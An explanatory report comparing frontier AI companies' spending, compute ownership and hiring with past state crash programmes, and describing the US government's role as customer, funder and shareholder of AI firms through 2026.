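According to the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion over five years and Apollo about $98 billion over fourteen, both in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so in today's money they cost about $33 billion and $147 billion.

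The companies report their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and gets $720–740 billion. The midpoint, $730 billion, is $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies would match the full cost of the Manhattan Project in about 17 days, and their spending for the year would pay for Apollo five times. The annual total is also about seven times the $100 billion a year that Goertzel and colleagues asked researchers at AGI-09 to imagine.

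A richer country can afford bigger projects, so it is fairer to compare spending as a share of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP. If US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026, the $730 billion the companies plan to spend is about 2.3% of it.

| Spending | Total in 2026 dollars | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about $33 billion | 5 years | 0.4% in the peak year |
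| Apollo | about $147 billion | 14 years | 0.4% in the peak year |
| Amazon's planned capital expenditure | $220 billion | 2026 | 0.7% |
| All four companies' planned capital expenditure | $720–740 billion | 2026 | 2.3% |

A programme that took 0.4% of GDP today would cost $128 billion a year. Each of the four companies plans to spend more than that, although Meta's planned $135–145 billion is only slightly more.

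These figures exaggerate how much the companies spend on anything like an AGI project. The totals include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and some of the data centres are outside the United States. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, according to a Financial Times analysis relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. But the owners of the AI chips rent them to other companies and run existing products on them as well as training their own models, and Epoch AI could not tell which use is the largest. In another analysis, it concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. The companies are also rivals that duplicate much of each other's work, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single effort.

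Even if only a sixth of the $730 billion went towards developing the most capable models, that would be about $120 billion a year, close to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks. The fraction is only illustrative, but it suggests that private companies can pay for a project on the scale of a national crash programme even if most of their capital expenditure has other purposes.

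A government could still afford to match them. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $730 billion would be roughly a tenth of its budget. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year, and the Manhattan Project took 1%. Federal spending on research and development reached almost 2% of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office, a share that would be about $640 billion today. Altman's prediction could therefore still come true, but the government would have to give AI nearly five times Apollo's peak share of the budget.

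### Who owns the computers

Spending figures leave some doubt about what the companies bought for AI, but data on the machines themselves help. Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, counting only machines that used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one at the time. Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the remainder had mixed ownership or large public subsidies.

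Public computing also grew during this time, but more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold each year, while that of private machines grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, those rates would multiply public capacity by 34 and private capacity by nearly 390.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It probably overstates the government share, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

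More recent estimates use chip sales, which cover much more of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments can own only part of the remaining 29%, which also includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and xAI.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made about 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. Governments probably own less AI computing than this figure suggests, because Epoch AI found that companies appear to own most of the computers in these projects. A government can help pay for a data centre, or speed up its construction, without owning the chips or deciding what anyone trains on them.

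Ownership matters less if a public body can rent what it needs. Pilz and colleagues point out that government agencies and universities can use companies' computers through cloud services, but that academics may be unable to afford more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time. Governments have more money than academics, but they would be renting from the same companies they had been expected to outspend.

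The gap is widest between the largest individual sites. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that China's LineShine, at a national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, is first in the November 2026 edition of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers by their speed on a standard numerical test. LineShine uses 42 megawatts. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list, uses 30 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, about 35 times as much as El Capitan. Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. Epoch AI's main database gives Colossus 2 a higher figure of 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first.

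Power is only a rough guide to performance, and LineShine is especially unsuited to AI because it has no specialised AI chips. A better unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In March 2025 El Capitan, the best American public machine on the list, had 22% of the performance of the original Colossus, then the leading company machine. Colossus was equal to about 200,000 H100s at the time, so El Capitan is equal to about 44,000. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* puts Colossus 2 and Abilene at about 2.1 million combined in November 2026, twenty months later. El Capitan has about 4% of the average capacity of those two sites.

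Listing in the Top500 is voluntary, so a government could have a larger machine that it does not report. But one as large as New Carlisle would be difficult to hide because it would need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI finds many company sites through satellite images and building permits.

### Public research money and the foundations of AI

The US government's spending on AI research is small in comparison, though hard to estimate well. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Biggest Scientific Breakthroughs Funded by the U.S. Government* (2024) gives "$3 billion+" a year, and the four companies spend $3 billion in a day and a half. The government figure is rough, comes from a popular list, and predates the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to science.

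The conclusion would hold even if that figure were several times too low. The US Government Accountability Office put all federal research and development, including medicine, weapons and space, at $179.5 billion a year in the early 2020s. Amazon alone plans to spend more than that on buildings and equipment in 2026. The two amounts are not quite comparable, because research budgets pay mainly for people and experiments. But training the most capable models takes a great deal of equipment, and federal research budgets contain little money for it.

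One reply is that the public had already paid for the hardest part. NASA and the US Air Force were the main early customers for integrated circuits, which they used in the Apollo guidance computer and the Minuteman missile. ARPA built the network that grew into the internet. American national laboratories worked on the extreme ultraviolet light that chip factories now use to print the finest circuits, and university researchers with public grants continued to study neural networks when companies showed little interest. Counting this spending toward the cost of AGI would make the government's share look much larger.

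This public funding is a good reason not to describe modern AI as a purely private achievement, but it does little to support the prediction that governments would build AGI. The money went to many separate purposes over several decades, and the results were mostly available to any company that could use them. Public institutions were prominent in the early stages and fell behind as the work became more expensive. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. The early writers who expected a state project had thought that the last stage, building the machine itself, would be too expensive or too important to leave to companies.

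Public funding of computing's foundations may even have made a state project less likely. Companies inherited a working chip industry, a global network and a large body of published research, so they could start on commercial models without first paying for these. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had to build its own industry for enriching uranium and making plutonium, because no private market for either existed.

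### Where the loop could break

The companies can keep increasing their spending only while someone is willing to finance it, and by late 2026 investors were becoming nervous. A Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, compares the four companies' investment with the cash their businesses brought in. In the first nine months of 2025 they invested $257 billion and brought in $402 billion. In the same period of 2026 they invested $497 billion and brought in $498 billion, which left almost nothing over. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta stopped buying back their own shares.

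The position was worse in the third quarter. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in, and that the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Google's managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, so the loop is weak at the point where a better model is supposed to bring in more money.

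The companies have turned to borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they bring in. If lenders refused, the companies could not increase their spending that fast, but they could still spend about as much as they do now from their own income if their existing businesses held up. A refusal alone would therefore not reduce their spending to the level of governments. OpenAI and Anthropic would be in more danger because they don't have a large older business to fall back on.

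A shortage of electricity could also stop the loop, and Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint. The leading machine's power needs have doubled about every year. If this continues, the leading machine in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies would have to obtain permits and scarce electrical equipment, and might face local opposition. They could avoid part of the problem by training one model across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done.

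Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading machine would need 600 megawatts in June 2026 and a gigawatt in June 2027. So far the companies have found power faster than this implied. New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt by November 2026. But a grid connection or a permit usually needs a public authority's approval, which gives governments some influence even over companies they don't fund.

The supply of chips is the other physical limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's total compute because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers use most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Yearly spending on AI equipment is already approaching $1 trillion, and supply shows some signs of strain. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because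 outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

A shortage of chips would make it harder for a government to catch up. US export controls keep the best American chips from Chinese companies, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Public laboratories elsewhere are also having trouble. Only 27 new machines joined the Top500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and ITPro attributes this to the big cloud companies buying up memory and other components. A government that decided to build its own AGI now would have to outbid those companies for parts or use its legal powers to get them first.

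## Why researchers gathered in companies and governments did not respond

Even a government that matched the companies' spending would have needed researchers who could train large neural networks and officials who saw a reason to start. Between 2012 and 2022, many leading researchers went to work for companies. Governments published strategies and paid for research, but there is no public sign that any began a crash programme for AGI.

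### How deep-learning researchers moved into companies

Researchers' move to companies began with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an annual image recognition contest. Their network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so repeating the work did not require a government's resources.

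Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in 1987, partly because he did not want Pentagon funding. After the contest, he and his students set up a company with no product and no other staff, and auctioned it in December 2012. Google bought it for $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person, outbidding Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a London start-up called DeepMind.

Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University in 2013 to start a research laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford the next year. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, and they made Google agree not to use their technology for military or intelligence purposes. The British government let a foreign company buy DeepMind, although Tomasik and Bostrom had expected states to seize promising projects. DeepMind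 was nowhere near AGI at the time, so the sale does not refute them, but it shows how easily a state could lose a leading laboratory before anyone in government thought it worth keeping.

The founders of OpenAI set out to compete with Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, but in Altman's plan a non-profit would own the technology and the government would be involved only as a regulator. He proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare building in California. The email became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

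OpenAI opened that December with $1 billion in pledges. Musk had suggested the figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In its account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI says it believed a non-profit was the right structure at the time but later concluded that it had to change that structure to attract enough capital.

### What the researchers earned

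According to emails from February 2016, OpenAI's standard offer was a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000. One researcher it wanted was earning about $765,000 a year at Google, mostly in shares, and Facebook had offered another about $1.25 million. The US government's general salary scale was capped at $160,300 that year.

In a 2013 online discussion prompted by Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, one commenter responded to the argument that governments can hire the smartest people because they are the richest organisations. The commenter thought that, beyond a certain salary, such people care more about their colleagues and the purpose of the work, so most top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 in government. The engineers did choose Google, but they never had to accept lower pay to do so, because the companies paid several times more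 than the government.

OpenAI's recruiting is better evidence that purpose mattered. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), the interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI had attracted so many leading researchers, often with much less money than its competitors. Altman replied that the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that this goal was so heretical that it put off 99% of people and left only talented and original ones. Money still mattered, since OpenAI's tax return shows it paid Sutskever, who had joined from Google, about $1.9 million in 2016. A government laboratory could have made the same pitch, but its officials would have had to defend the goal to a legislature when most scientists found it foolish.

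### Industry's share of people and models

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift. MIT Sloan, the business school where Ahmed worked, summarised their finding by saying that industry was taking the lead in basic research that universities used to do.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
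| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Ten largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 standard tests that came from companies, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Companies also hired AI professors about eight times as often as in 2006. But university researchers still wrote most of the conference papers, and even in 2020, 62% of them involved no company researchers. Universities fell behind mainly in building the largest models. In 2021, companies' models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as universities' models.

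The gap suggests that many researchers joined companies to use their computers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* lists data, computing power and skilled staff as three advantages that companies had over universities. These are hard to separate, because researchers who wanted to train very large models needed very large machines, and companies owned most of them. Public computing fell well short of what researchers wanted. On Canada's national research network, for example, demand for the chips used in AI grew 25-fold after 2013, and the network could meet only a fifth of it. To attract these researchers, a government would therefore have had to buy the computers too.

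More recent figures show hardly any role for public bodies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. That leaves two for all other kinds of organisation combined, including charities and government laboratories. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, using criteria such as citations and technical advances, so the count is incomplete and would miss any secret models.

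### Why classified work was at a disadvantage

Academic researchers build their reputations by publishing, and companies let them keep publishing. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing research was the right policy for OpenAI in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to AGI.

Apple's experience shows how secrecy could make it harder to hire AI researchers. In February 2016, when Apple's AI researchers could not publish, one of OpenAI's founders wrote that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash but that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason, but Apple thought it important enough to change, and told researchers that December that they could publish. A classified government laboratory would have been as secretive as Apple and paid less.

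Publication also helped companies build on each other's work. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that handles language well, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without. Some of that difference may come from the companies' fame, but the transformer was clearly both a scientific and a commercial advance. The staff of a secret project could have read the paper as soon as anyone else, but they could not have discussed their own results with the Google researchers, and the project could not easily have hired people who wanted credit for their next idea.

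Citizenship was another obstacle. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and six of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper were born abroad. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about two thirds of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their undergraduate degree in another country. Some of them had since become citizens, but a classified project would still have had far fewer candidates than Google. A government can relax such rules in an emergency. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project, while the United States was at war with Italy.

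Companies also had customers to learn from. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 and collected the instructions they typed. It then paid people to write good answers to such instructions and to rank the model's answers, and used both to train a new version. These reviewers preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT. A secret model would have had far fewer users, and security rules might have kept its developers from seeing what many of those users typed.

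A secret agency can still keep up with outside researchers. Tomasik considered most of the US government slow with computers, but he made exceptions for DARPA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, a few years before American academics did in the 1970s. But no large industry was competing for those mathematicians, whereas Google and Facebook wanted the same AI researchers that a government would have needed.

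Companies have since become much more secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers released the training code for notable models about as often as they withheld it in 2020, but withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen by 89% since 2017. A researcher who chose a classified laboratory over a company would now give up less than before, except in pay.

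### The protest at Google over Project Maven

Some researchers also objected to military work on principle. In April 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google agreed to help, but most of its employees only found out in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

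In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. That October it decided not to compete for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

The protesters were few, but Google would have had trouble replacing its best AI researchers, and the Maven contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue. It is much less clear that the protesters could have stopped a project with a budget in the tens of billions. The Pentagon found other contractors for Maven, and the heads of Amazon and Microsoft said their companies would keep working with the military. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals soon afterwards, most were neutral or positive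 about Pentagon-funded research. The protest kept one leading company out of some military work for several years, but it does not explain why no government built AGI.

Staff objections had less effect in 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The company described further restrictions, but Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, publicly dismissed them as "window dressing", according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Altman admitted that the company had rushed the agreement, but he defended it.

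### What governments knew and did

In the 2013 discussion of Tomasik's essay, another commenter suggested that governments might overlook AGI until it was too late, since most were "still in the process of noticing the internet". This was only partly right, because officials in Washington had noticed AGI by 2016 but concluded it was a long way off.

The White House's National Science and Technology Council published two documents on AI that October. The first, a policy report, called AGI "General AI" and endorsed the view of private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. The report advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. But it asked officials to watch for AI milestones at home and abroad, and asked companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. It put unclassified federal spending on AI research at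 about $1.1 billion in 2015. The second, a research plan, aimed federal money at work that companies were unlikely to pay for themselves.

In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend $2 billion on AI over several years. Its managers thought existing machine learning methods had serious limits, so it wanted to develop what it called a third wave of AI, systems that could reason about their context. OpenAI released its first GPT model the same year, and made much of its progress over the next few years by training larger versions of that model. DARPA's choice was reasonable for a research agency, since companies were already paying for larger neural networks, but it left those companies to pursue the approach that worked best.

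Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired it, and the other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It recommended that Congress double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, up from about $1.5 billion in 2021. It also proposed an academy to train digital staff for the government, because it regarded the shortage of skilled people as the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI.

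The commission focused much more on competition with China than on AGI. It asked the government to monitor progress towards more general systems but did not propose that the government build one. Even the research budget it proposed was more than Congress would accept, and federal spending on AI has remained a small fraction of the $32 billion.

Britain's government came closer to treating AGI as a matter of policy. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI whose goals conflict with people's), but it did not announce a project to build AGI. In October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some officials evidently understood by then how much depended on computing power, and they used their authority to hold back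 a rival while leaving development to American companies.

A secret programme was possible in theory, but a large one would have needed well-known researchers, and their absence would have been noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Between 2012 and 2022, by contrast, the leading deep learning researchers published constantly under the names of their companies and universities.

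### OpenAI's approaches to governments

OpenAI reportedly gave the US government an early chance to get involved. According to a New Yorker account relayed in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman told US intelligence officials at a 2017 meeting that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. The intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". China did publish a national AI plan that year, but it was a broad strategy for research and industry.

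Altman was asking for more than the federal government's entire 2015 unclassified budget for AI research. He argued that a foreign power might build AGI first, the same argument Chalmers had heard from the cadets at West Point. That argument depends on there being a rival, so once officials could not find the Chinese project, they had little reason left to pay. Even if they had paid, the money alone would not have made the project government-led as Anderson-Samways and Delaney define the term.

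PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, which draws on the same New Yorker article, describes a more aggressive idea. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested that the company could get world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against each other. Jack Clark, then its policy director, called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every nation has to fund OpenAI because it becomes dangerous not to. OpenAI calls the description ridiculous and says nobody took such a plan seriously. The idea could only have worked on governments that already feared AGI, and the intelligence officials' reaction suggests that the US government did not.

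Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* quotes Altman as saying in 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, although he apparently did not expect this to happen.

### Why AI had no equivalent of nuclear fission

Governments may have shown little interest because AI never had a single demonstration like the discovery of fission. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within weeks physicists in several countries had confirmed it and begun to discuss a bomb. AI progressed through better translation, photo search, voice assistants and programming tools. Even ChatGPT looked like another consumer product. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared it to the Netscape web browser and the iPod, which had brought existing technologies to the public.

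But the history of the bomb shows that a demonstration was not enough to start a crash programme. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about fission in August 1939, and the committee Roosevelt set up in response began with $6,000 for experiments. The US Army did not take over until the summer of 1942. Meanwhile, two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their estimate was too low, but it persuaded the British government to study the possibility of a bomb properly. The British study then helped convince the Americans that scientists could build one in time to affect the war.

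Nobody could give officials a similar calculation for AGI. The closest equivalent was a set of "scaling laws" that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. These predict how much better a language model will get at guessing the next word with more computing power, data and parameters. They don't predict which abilities the model will gain, so officials could not use them to work out how large a model would have to be to do a scientist's work, or what it would cost.

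AI did have one dramatic public demonstration in this period, in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Within days the South Korean government announced that it would put about $860 million into AI over five years. This suggests that a striking event can prompt governments to spend money on AI. But the government spent the money on ordinary AI research, partly through an institute that it set up with companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. South Korea's leaders had concluded from AlphaGo's win that AI was important to the economy, which gave them no reason to take AGI development away from companies.

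### Procurement rules, market ideology and doubt about AGI

Procurement rules may have held governments back as well. The Pentagon plans its budget about two years ahead and usually has to describe what it wants before it can buy it, which suits aircraft better than software that changes every few months. It opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to get around some of these problems. The rules help explain why the military was slow to buy AI, but a government can bypass them when it thinks the need is urgent. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which committed billions of dollars to companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, and the first Americans outside clinical trials were vaccinated that December.

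A preference for markets is another possible reason governments did not respond. Both the Obama and Trump administrations expected companies to lead in AI, and the 2016 research plan deliberately left commercial work to them. But this preference had limits, since Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry in 2022. It also would not explain why governments with a stronger tradition of industrial planning, such as those of France, Japan and China, left the leading models to companies too.

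Doubt that AGI was near fits the evidence better. In its 2016 report, the White House gave this doubt as its reason for doing little about AGI, and most researchers would have agreed. In a survey that year, 352 machine-learning researchers gave on average a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. A finance ministry would have found it hard to justify a crash programme for something so distant, even after AlphaGo or a better translation service. The same doubt would also explain Altman's experience in 2017. The officials he met investigated whether China had a project, but if they had thought AGI was only a few years away, they should have been interested in OpenAI's own plans too.

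The doubt affected companies differently because they could sell what they built along the way even if AGI never came. It also lasted longest among people who saw only the finished products. Later events are consistent with this explanation. By 2026 US officials were worried enough about the newest models to press companies to stagger their releases, and OpenAI waited for the US government's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The procurement rules and the preference for private companies remained, but the models had become far more capable.

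## The United States government as customer, funder and shareholder

Since 2025 the US government has worked much more closely with frontier companies, those whose AI models are among the most capable of the time. It buys their models for soldiers and civil servants and has brought the companies into a research programme at its national laboratories. It has also taken shares in chipmakers, though not in OpenAI or Anthropic. Each of these ties could in principle lead to a government-led AGI project. A dominant customer could tell a supplier what to build, a national laboratory could train its own AGI, and a controlling shareholder could replace the managers who decide when training starts. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of this had happened.

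### Military contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), and was meant to produce "agentic" tools, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Even the full $800 million is only about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest every ten hours.

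The Pentagon got more from these contracts than software licences. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build military prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat. All four contracts also provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other, which should help the companies fit their products to military problems and give officials a closer view of the technology than an ordinary customer has.

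The Pentagon also wanted some influence over how a model behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports on a contract document in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. Models refuse requests largely because their developers train them to, so OpenAI might have had to retrain a model to meet this requirement. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected this wording and that the signed contract leaves it out. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was one, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

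Whichever account is right, the request concerned a special version of OpenAI's existing technology. It gave the Pentagon no power over when OpenAI would train its next model.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX (which had taken over xAI). The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work. Some of the companies were still settling the details that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the Pentagon did not say whether or how much it would pay them.

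Before then, Anthropic was the only frontier company whose models the Pentagon used in classified work. The Pentagon began replacing them after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and by September it had moved about 90% of the work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind.

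With several suppliers, the Pentagon can bargain harder and switch more easily, but it can only choose among models that companies have already decided to train. Michael worries, as a customer would, about backing a supplier that falls behind. The head of a government-led project would have to keep the project itself from falling behind.

For unclassified work, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, and more than 1.3 million of its staff had used the platform by May 2026. It offered Google's Gemini at first and added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The tools were still weaker than those available to the public. One official told DefenseScoop that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let them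 build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox.

These contracts come closer to the acquisition condition than to the control condition. A military that can run a model on its own secure networks for any lawful purpose can do much of what an owner could. But OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using the model for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reported terms of the contracts also don't allow the Pentagon to start or stop a training run.

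### Civilian agencies and America.gov

A federal purchasing programme called OneGov supplies AI to civilian agencies at almost no cost, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Anthropic, for example, charged eligible agencies $1 per user. In October 2026 it announced a new agreement that charges by use, with a 40% discount and no minimum, and extends the offer to state and local governments. Anthropic estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. If that estimate is right, the agencies would pay $1.5 billion for AI with a list price of $2.5 billion.

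Government work may become a good business for these companies, but they did not need it to get started. In earlier computing, by contrast, government agencies and defence contractors were often a supplier's main customers, and losing one might have forced the supplier to close or change its plans. By late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, several hundred times the size of the federal workforce.

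The government's most visible AI product also depends on companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services using about 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told CNBC that it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Google confirmed its part, but SpaceX had not announced its involvement when Engadget published *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, and the White House named no AI company in its fact sheet.

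Gebbia described the chatbot as trained specifically on the US government as its one source of truth. The chatbot runs on Gemini and Grok, so he probably meant that it looks up official pages and answers from them. The government plans to let people use the site in 2027 for tasks such as applying for a passport. It chose what the chatbot does and which sources it uses, but it did not direct the development of Gemini or Grok.

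The government uses its purchases to influence how models answer. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into new contracts and to reserve the right to end a contract if the supplier will not fix a violation. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording for these terms, as The Vanguard USA reports in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The budget office exempts national security systems from its rules but encourages agencies to follow them there.

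If a company sells the same model to everyone, such a rule could affect what all its customers get. But the company could instead comply by adding instructions to the version it sells to the government, or give up the sale. The rule therefore gives the government some influence over a finished product, but much less than either condition of the test requires.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a public AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its goal is to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories, runs it. The order requires the department to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic equipment in one system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers will use the platform to train models on scientific data and to build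 AI agents that test hypotheses. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

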